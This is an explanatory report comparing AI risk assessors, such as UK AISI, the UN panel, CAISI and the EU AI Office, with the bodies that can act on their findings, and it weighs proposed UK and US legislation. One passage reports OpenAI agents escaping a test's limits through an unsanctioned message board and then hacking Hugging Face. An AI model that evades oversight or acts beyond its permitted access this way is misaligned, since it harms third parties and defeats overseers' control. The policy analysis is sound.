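# Who can act on AI risk assessments from bodies that cannot enforce them

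## Who assesses AI risk and who has the power to act

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how well safeguards against it work. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build, mostly in the United States and China. Since 2023, governments, the United Nations, non-profit groups and the companies themselves have set up bodies to assess these risks. Few of these assessors can act on their findings by holding back a model, changing a law or dropping a supplier. Those powers belong to decision-makers: ministers, regulators, legislatures, courts and company chief executives. An assessor's mandate, or formal authority, determines whether it may study a risk, advise on it or decide what to do about it.

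### Five kinds of assessor

International panels, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, summarise research for many governments at once. The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives its 40 experts the task of writing one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel may form working groups, consult outsiders and brief the Assembly up to twice a year. It has no right to demand documents from companies or answers from governments, and its remit excludes military AI.

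State testing institutes run experiments on the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, often before release. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that the institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not aim to declare any system safe. It may evaluate models, do research and share what it learns with ministers, regulators, companies and the public, but companies choose whether to share information with it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, found that the first American and Japanese institutes were also technical bodies inside government, with a brief confined to advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

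Think tanks and scenario writers, who write stories with specific dates about how AI might develop, can publish without anyone's permission, but a think tank's charter gives it no authority over anyone else. In 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed that the most capable models should have standing safety reports and an early-warning system, similar to what the EU's Seveso rules require of chemical plants. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found no such scheme in any of the jurisdictions they studied for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

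Outside evaluators are private organisations that test other companies' models. METR, one of the best known, has no public founding document that gives it a place in the process. Developers let it test models before release, and its agreement with each developer sets what it may do. According to evaluators cited by Schwab and colleagues, such access is inconsistent and testing time runs to days rather than weeks. METR also has a contract with the EU AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that polices the largest AI models, to help with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

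Reviewers inside AI companies get the most information, and get it first. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and advises whether the safeguards (measures a developer adds to prevent misuse) are good enough. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision.

### Assessing, recommending and deciding

These mandates mix three easily confused functions: assessment, recommendation and decision. A tester who reports that a model's safeguards failed in eight out of ten attempts is making an assessment. If the tester adds that the company should not release the model until the safeguards hold, that is a recommendation. The decision is made by someone with the authority to delay the release.

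The UN panel may only assess risks. UK AISI measures what models can do and also recommends ways to reduce the risks, according to a ministerial answer of 27 March 2026 in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations to an executive within the company. The EU AI Office can assess and recommend, and it is part of the European Commission, which can decide.

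*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a related division from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Bovens considers an organisation accountable when outsiders can observe its conduct and a competent body can both require it to justify that conduct and impose consequences. An assessor with no other power can supply the information, but someone else has to demand the justification and impose the consequences. If nobody does, accurate information about a dangerous model may change nothing.

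### Who holds which power

The developer has the most immediate power over a model, since it can delay the release, limit it to chosen customers or cancel it. The European Commission has a similar legal power. *Article 93* of the AI Act allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the Commission notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these powers apply from 2 August 2026 and fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover.

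The power to compel access or information is a separate one, and it may be more useful to a tester. UK AISI and its American counterpart have to ask for access, but the AI Office can require a provider to open a model to evaluation, including its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. A provider that refuses faces fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

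The United States government can use export controls to restrict online access to AI models as well as shipments of hardware. In June 2026, such controls forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to temporarily suspend access to its newest models. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world’s most advanced AI* treats the suspension as a warning to countries that depend on American AI.

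Legislatures can create new powers, but they are slow. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place binding duties on AI developers. Schwab and colleagues found that none had passed by 30 July 2026, and that the Brazilian bill had been pending for more than three years.

Bank supervisors and utility regulators have power over the firms that use a model, but not over the firm that made it. They can often act without new legislation. None of the five sets of financial guidance on AI in the same study is a statute, but the researchers classed 15 of the 21 provisions in them as enforceable because of the supervisor's relationship with the firm. For example, a licensed bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance on AI puts its licence at risk.

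Buyers and insurers can act through contracts. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires checks before a government system goes into use and again after a major update to the model, but it binds only companies that want to sell to the state. An insurer can refuse to cover a business that runs a model with a known fault, or charge it a higher premium.

The remaining option is the courts, which act when somebody sues, usually after the harm has happened. How much they can add depends on who has the right to sue. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act gives EU citizens no right of their own to sue under it. A European who wants the Act enforced against a developer therefore depends on the authorities.

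### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues counted how often one body both assesses AI and holds power over it. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the five researchers collected laws, guidance, strategies and bills from nineteen countries and the European Union. They chose places that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. They split each text into single provisions and recorded who has to do what, and with what legal force, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to propose many of the entries and checked these against the original texts. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each country.

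They found 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22%, are binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Of the 136 provisions that call for someone to test or check an AI system, six are binding. Only two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment.

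Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI: the EU, Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. Only the EU's body, the AI Office, can act on what it finds. The researchers listed every public body that the texts name, 144 in all. Thirty-one of them exist specifically for AI, and four of those have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two authorities in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that has so far only been proposed in a bill. Nearly half of the 144 bodies have some enforcement powers, but almost all of these are older ministries and regulators that took on AI later. Findings do not reliably reach these ministries and regulators, because fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority.

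The study is a working paper that leaves out the United States and China, where the frontier developers are, as well as defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished powers. It records rules as written, so it cannot show whether a body with strong powers ever uses them. Bodies without legal power may also be able to secure compliance. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The researchers acknowledge that the EU's lead in coverage is partly a result of their method, because they built their categories partly from EU law. The finding about the evaluation institutes is more reliable because it concerns the authority that governments gave them, which is documented.

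### One failed safeguard in three jurisdictions

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. A Californian company plans to release a frontier model worldwide in a week and has given a government institute access to it for pre-deployment testing. The testers find a prompt that bypasses the safeguards and gets usable help with a chemical weapon in eight out of ten attempts.

If the testers work for UK AISI, they can tell the company, recommend a fix, and warn ministers and regulators. They cannot delay the release, and it is doubtful that anyone else in the British government can. In January 2026, a parliamentarian raised almost the same case, asking ministers how they could delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute thought could help people build such weapons. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use,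 in an exchange the UK Parliament published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation on chemical and biological incidents. He did not mention any power over the release itself, though he would have had every reason to if ministers had one.

Once the model is on sale in Britain, more people can act. Public bodies can refuse to buy it, and bank supervisors can tell banks to keep it away from sensitive systems. Ofcom, the communications regulator, may already know about the flaw, since Narayan told a UK Parliament committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom's staff. Ministers can use the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content, as one of them told the Commons (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). Parliament could also give the institute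 a veto for future cases. When a member asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the government again answered that regulation belongs at the point of use (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026).

In the United States, the testers would belong to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, which had been renamed CAISSI by October 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. It could not block the release, and the public might never hear of the flaw. But its parent department administers export controls, so the government could quickly cut off foreign access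 to the model. The testers would also be close to decision-makers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the unit's senior officials would answer to White House staff, though nothing obliges those staff to act on a bad test result. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but it does not let the state veto a release. People the model later harmed could sue.

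In the EU, the finding would go to the AI Office, which prefers to start by talking to the company. If that failed, the Commission could demand better safeguards or have the model taken off the European market. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand safeguards only after carrying out or commissioning an evaluation. A British or American test result could start the process but not replace that evaluation. The Act requires authorities to respond to serious incidents involving certain high-risk AI systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* explains that for general-purpose models the Act leaves the response to the Commission's discretion.

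The company's chief executive could stop the release in all three places on the day the testers called.

### How far a finding gets

Uptake is what decision-makers do with an assessment, and it comes in degrees. In the invented case, five steps would look like this:

1. Received: the chief executive, or a minister, has the test result and has read it.
2. Cited: the company mentions the test in its release documents, or the minister mentions it in a speech.
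3. Formally answered: one of them replies on the record to the finding itself, and accepts or rejects it with reasons.
4. Decision changed: the company delays the release or rebuilds the safeguards, and would not otherwise have done so.
5. Outcome changed: fewer people get help with a chemical weapon than would have got it without the test.

In an answer of March 2026, the British government said UK AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, fixed before release. If that is right, private reports changed developers' decisions without anyone citing them in public. But the answer comes from the department that funds the institute, and it does not list the flaws, so an outsider cannot check whether the companies had already found some of them. Even when a report changes a decision, the outcome may stay the same. The MP Anneliese Dodds complained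 in the Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images.

Citation is the easiest step to count but the least informative, because citing a finding takes almost no effort and can serve purposes that have little to do with it. On 16 June 2026, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested two new Anthropic models before their release, offering this as evidence that the government takes AI security seriously. A peer then asked for a law that would let the institute delay dangerous launches. The minister replied by praising sector regulators. Speakers named the institute repeatedly that day, but the government did not change its position on the institute's powers.

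Officials also look for supporting reports after they have made up their minds, and a single alarming incident can lead to both a report and a new policy without either causing the other. Showing that an assessment influenced a decision requires evidence of what the decision-maker intended beforehand, a change that matches something specific in the assessment, and a check for other causes. If the company in the invented case announced a delay the day after the testers called, that would look like influence, but its own staff might have found the same flaw a week earlier.

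## The case for giving assessors power

Supporters of stronger powers see a basic flaw in the British arrangement, which lets a company release a model even after testers have found it dangerous and told everyone who ought to know. They argue that a finding lowers a risk only when somebody acts on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, took this position in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group called UK AISI's technical capacity world-class but said that AISI depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

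### What a developer gains from release

A developer earns money by releasing a model and can lose customers to rivals while it waits. If criminals misuse the model, most of the harm falls on other people. The developer therefore has reason to accept risks that the public would not.

This can stop a correct finding from changing a company's decision, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that fixing a model's safeguards would take a month and cost the company $500 million in lost business. An attack using the model would do $100 billion of damage, and the courts would make the company pay $10 billion of that. Before testing, everyone puts the chance of an attack at one in a thousand. The expected damage is $100 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so release is the better choice even counting everybody's losses. Then testers show that the chance is one in a hundred.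 The expected damage rises to $1 billion, and waiting becomes the better choice. But the company's own expected loss rises only from $10 million to $100 million, so it still gains by releasing.

The same arithmetic implies that companies will make cheap fixes without legal pressure. If removing the flaw took three days and cost about $50 million, the company would do it to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. This fits the British government's statement that developers fixed vulnerabilities UK AISI reported to them. Those fixes are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if a fix took months.

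"No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other groups had made a similar argument in a letter to Senate leaders that September (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). They accused AI companies of repeatedly releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) compared AI to social media, where in his view Congress did nothing and left the platforms to regulate themselves.

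The most direct evidence for this argument would be a case in which a developer released a model against a tester's advice. Neither Jacobs's statement nor the coalition's letter gives one.

### Testing by consent

A tester who needs permission can be turned away, as Ritchie pointed out about UK AISI in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (August 2026). The coalition that wrote to the Senate said voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

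Relying on companies' consent may also skew which models get tested. Companies that invite testers in are probably more careful than average, so the most worrying model could be one that nobody outside its company has examined. Schiff would address this with a law that puts independent monitors inside all AI companies.

An incident in July 2026 gave these arguments more force in Britain. Several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote about the incident to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister and a defender of voluntary testing (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments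 were enough, what reporting rules applied to such incidents, and how confident ministers were that developers tested their models properly before release.

The incident is better evidence for compulsory reporting and oversight of testing than for a veto over releases. The agents did their damage during a test, so a regulator whose powers began at release would have been too late to prevent it.

### What sector regulators cannot reach

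The British government usually answers that existing regulators can deal with AI where people use it. Ritchie replies that some harms come from the model itself. His examples include a model that starts sexual conversations with children, one that helps somebody hack a bank or make a biological weapon, and one that escapes human control and causes damage without any user. Only the developer can carry out the remedies, which range from better safeguards to limits on access to not building the model at all.

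If the bank's supervisor tells it to stop using a model, an attacker outside the bank can still use the same model. The supervisor would also struggle to judge how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is, because the people who know how to test for such flaws work at UK AISI.

The shortage of expertise is the easier of these problems to solve, because regulators can ask the institute for help, and Ofcom's staff already talk to it. But regulators would still lack authority over the developer, however much they learned.

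### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal

On 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated British regulator with powers to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when somebody identifies harm. Each power would change what happens in the hypothetical chemical-weapon case from the previous section.

Compelled access would matter if the company had never let the testers examine the model. At present, the flaw would stay hidden until a user found it. With this power, the regulator could require the company to allow testing, much as the EU's AI Office already can.

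Once the testers had their result, the regulator could set conditions on release. It could, for example, forbid a British launch until the safeguards held up in a repeat test. In the arithmetic above, this is the power that changes the company's decision, because the company could no longer lawfully save $500 million by releasing without the fix.

The power to intervene after harm lets a regulator respond to problems the tests missed. Testers try only the attacks they think of, and people keep finding new ones after a model is on sale. A regulator that could act only before release could do nothing about a harmful prompt that someone discovered a month later.

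The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal goes further than an earlier plan for British legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the government's science department wanted a bill to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute a body at arm's length from ministers. That bill would have held companies to promises they had chosen themselves, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan would let the regulator choose the conditions.

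The main practical limit on a British regulator's power is that most frontier developers are abroad. The regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not stop its release elsewhere, so an attacker in another country could still use it. The developer might also decide that Britain was too small a market to justify a month's delay everywhere else. This limit applies far less to the US government, which has authority over the American companies themselves.

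### Who would assess and who would decide in three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the work of assessing and deciding differently.

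| Bill | Who would assess | Who would decide | Same body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version) | Private verification organisations | The government, through the Commerce Department | No |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Private verification organisations | The government, which would have to approve each advanced model before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce, with some powers for CAISI | Partly |

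The FRONTIER Act separates the two jobs most clearly. In the July version, an Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the private verifiers (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders against a model, and a court could review those orders. The separation is incomplete because the department that acts on the verifiers' findings would also control their licences.

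Under an earlier draft, a verifier that found a product too dangerous to release could not stop it, but a state or federal attorney general could then ask a court to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The same article says the drafters wanted private verifiers, rather than funding for CAISI to run the tests, because the tests still have to be invented. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that he expects competing verifiers to keep up with the technology better than fixed rules would.

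The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving an assessor power. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, which today can only test models by agreement, could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

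### A developer's version

Anthropic also wants a law that would let the government block dangerous models. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

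A company spokesperson said that the draft put into legal form proposals that Anthropic had been advocating since June. That month, export controls also made the company suspend its newest models, so it had recently experienced a government stopping a model without a process designed for the purpose.

The draft sets a high threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Under that wording, the government could not block a model in the chemical-weapon case, however many people were at risk.

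Many supporters of regulation were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. He thought the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Both sides accepted that the government should have a legal power to step in, but they disagreed about how easily it should be able to do so.

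### Capture, delay and unused powers

A regulator may end up serving the companies it regulates. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In Britain, Onwurah raised a similar concern in her letter to Narayan. She objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior lobbying job at Anthropic.

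*Congress moves at tech pace*, which defends the FRONTIER Act, points to a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether the private verifiers remain independent. But that office has no enforcement powers either, so this safeguard would depend on somebody acting on the report. A firmer safeguard is to stop developers from funding the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts with the government restrict outside work.

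The federation also objects to combining too many functions in one office, whether or not anyone has captured it. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models need early government review and decides which models meet it. If the director makes a mistake, no qualified outsider can catch it. The federation proposes that the research centres assess models and federal agencies make the final decision. It accepts that the extra step would take time and money. The objection supports separating assessors from decision-makers, but it doesn't weaken the case for a legal power to block models.

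Staffing is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed requirement relying on CAISI would be only as strong as the agency's capacity, because the agency would have to keep pace with every frontier release. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about that bill.

Congress could pay for more staff. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the FRONTIER Act's predecessor would have given CAISI a partly regulatory role and $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that would have to be built from nothing.

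Even with more money, testers would still have to decide what to test for. The Tony Blair Institute noted that experts disagree about which risks are most pressing and how to evaluate future systems, and that developers know far more than governments do. A legal standard based on a poor test could hold back a safe model or let a dangerous one through. Jacobs says her bill can adapt as the technology changes. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and his co-authors consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

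Finally, a regulator may not use the powers it has. Blocking a popular product is politically risky, and a high legal threshold gives a hesitant official a reason to wait. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act at the Foundation for American Innovation say the Secretary would step in only when catastrophe was imminent. The July version of the bill partly compensates by letting state attorneys general who opt in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as the US attorney general could.

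The MONITOR Act addresses hesitation by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, whereas under an emergency power it could be released unless the regulator intervened. But an understaffed regulator would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

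## The case for keeping assessors without power

Defenders of the British arrangement accept that UK AISI cannot stop a release, but they think it would learn less if it could, because companies show more to testers who cannot punish them. They add that scientists speak more freely when somebody else makes the decision, and that rival governments find non-binding advice easier to accept.

### Why a company might prefer testers without power

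A company might turn away testers who have the power to order fixes. In the previous section's invented example, fixing the flaw would cost the company $500 million and spare it an expected loss of $100 million, so an order to fix it would leave the company $400 million worse off. If the company sees a 30% chance that testers will find such a flaw, inviting testers with that power has an expected cost of $120 million. Inviting testers who can only advise costs almost nothing, and they may find flaws that are cheap to fix and that the company is glad to fix. A company with a free choice would therefore admit only the advisers.

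A law can force a company to hand over a model, as the EU's AI Act does, but it is harder to force the company's engineers to be helpful. Testers also want early versions, explanations of how the safeguards work and sometimes a copy with the safeguards switched off. eWeek reported that UK AISI ran its July 2026 cyber tests with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) disabled. A company that feared punishment could supply the legal minimum and have lawyers check every answer.

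Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to penalise pilots, has collected confidential reports of safety mistakes from them. American pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because it can suspend their licences. But the scheme also relies on the FAA's power. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which is attractive only because the FAA could otherwise impose one.

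The company in the example welcomes the advisers partly because it can ignore findings that would be expensive to act on. The government can still use those findings as advance warning. Narayan, the AI minister, says the institute passes what it learns to national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can strengthen vital systems before a model comes out.

### The British government's defence

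In October 2025, a UK parliamentarian asked the government to assess how compulsory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. Narayan replied that the institute worked in "voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30 models since November 2023, but he did not provide the assessment. Six months later, when asked about requiring independent safety assessments, he told Parliament that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment.

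The April answer again gave the total as over 30 models. That figure is a minimum, so it is hard to judge the pace of testing from it. Narayan told the UK Parliament that the government gives no "running commentary" on access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. This was in response to a January 2026 question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of frontier models the institute tests. The government has also not said how many vulnerabilities developers fixed.

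Narayan gave a fuller defence on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had early access to models because of a law. He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, although none of these companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. He attributed this "very tenuous" access to "capability, not statute", meaning the expertise the state had built up. He did not rule out a law, but said any change should be judged by whether it preserved the outcome. eWeek's August report of a refusal to rule out legislation drew on this testimony.

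Narayan's point about other countries' laws needed qualifying 25 days after he spoke, when the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. His claim that Britain's access is unique also counts against the idea that companies cooperate because a tester lacks power. Japan's institute has no regulatory powers either, yet by his account it does not get the same access. Expertise explains the difference better, and a British law would not have to remove that expertise.

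In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors at first. This supports his view that laws fail without expert institutions, but it does not show that expert institutions can do without laws, since the 1833 Act allowed the inspectors to enter mills and fine their owners. He also promised in the speech to "legislate wherever necessary".

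### What UK AISI does not see

At the July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard said that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a short testing window had limited it to interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, pointed to the results in the companies' safety documents and offered the committee more detail.

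Both accounts can be true, because the institute may have run many tests without checking the version that customers received. A company can change its safeguards in the last days before a release, and a test of an earlier version cannot show whether the changes worked.

The institute may not have access to some developers. In May 2026, Narayan told MPs that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). But when he described its access in July, he named only Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, not xAI or Meta. "Engaged with" could also mean much less than a full test.

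The greatest weakness appeared in September, when the institute lost access to companies that had previously cooperated. In July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" (quoted in Oxford Martin School, 2026, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI, though similar American organisations had received it. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute reportedly would not get these models either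 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The White House was behind at least part of this. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them (relayed in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible.

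The launches went ahead, and ministers could only ask for the models. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The lobbying may have worked, but *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, treated the reversal as part of a softer American stance on international AI safety. Two days earlier, the president's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. Either way, the reversal allowed companies to share their models again but did not oblige them to.

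### What access depends on

The September episode suggests that companies pay close attention to governments that can hurt them. A request from Washington was apparently enough to make them withhold models from testers they had worked with for years. Anthropic had also been through the June export controls. Companies have other reasons to please their home government, so fear may not fully explain their response. But UK AISI's lack of power did not protect its access.

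It is less clear that companies cooperate because they fear a future British law. If they did, cooperation should have weakened as ministers repeatedly said that AI should be regulated at the point of use. Yet Narayan says the institute tested all the recent core models from the three main developers. But the threat of legislation never disappeared, and being part of government may help even without a specific threat. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, summarises research which found that the first institutes had more leverage with companies unwilling to comply because they were part of government.

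If a British law had required testing, the White House's request would still have stood, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between defying Washington and delaying their British launches. But they would have had a commercial reason to ask the White House to reconsider, whereas under the voluntary system they lost nothing by leaving the institute out.

The access argument would be much weaker if Britain made testing compulsory and companies still shared early versions and their engineers' time as freely as before. Evidence from the EU may come sooner, because the same companies now face a regulator there, the AI Office, that can demand access. If they show the AI Office as much as they show UK AISI, and as early, that would suggest that power does not deter cooperation. If they give the AI Office only the legal minimum while still helping UK AISI freely, the British government's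 caution would look justified.

### Candour and acceptance

One argument for keeping assessors without power is that a company's lawyers will attack a finding that can block its product, so the scientists testing it have reason to report only what would survive in court. Scientists who only advise can report an early warning sign and say how uncertain it is.

But a tester that needs a company's permission has reason to be tactful, because the company could deny it access to the next model after an embarrassing report. Iyer notes fears that this need for good relations with companies could undermine the institutes' independence. A lack of power also does not guarantee openness, since CAISI has no power over releases and no longer publishes its research.

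In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, David Guston (2001) described how a body can work between scientists and politicians without either side taking it over. Such an organisation includes people from both sides, produces things both can use, and answers to each separately. It stays stable by satisfying both. UK AISI partly fits this description, since it answers to ministers and employs scientists whose work other researchers can judge. But it also has to satisfy the companies, which control the models and have money at stake. Guston's theory does not explain how a body stays independent of the firms it examines.

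Even an assessor that satisfies both sides can be shut down. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment set out policy options without choosing between them so that both parties could use its reports, but Congress cut off its funding in 1995.

The argument about rival governments draws on a theory of what makes scientific advice effective. Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, studied environmental and agricultural programmes and identified three qualities:

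- Salience: the advice is relevant to what decision-makers need.
- Credibility: the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate.
- Legitimacy: the people affected believe that the process was unbiased, respected their values and treated opposing interests fairly.

They found that improving one of these qualities usually weakens the others somewhat. A power to block releases would make an assessor's findings more salient, because nobody could ignore them. It might also make them less legitimate to a government whose companies stood to lose. The UN panel avoids this problem by writing policy-neutral reports, which do not tell any government what to do. However, a lack of legal power is not one of the three qualities. A regulator with fair procedures could have all three, and a powerless body that a rival government distrusted might lack legitimacy.

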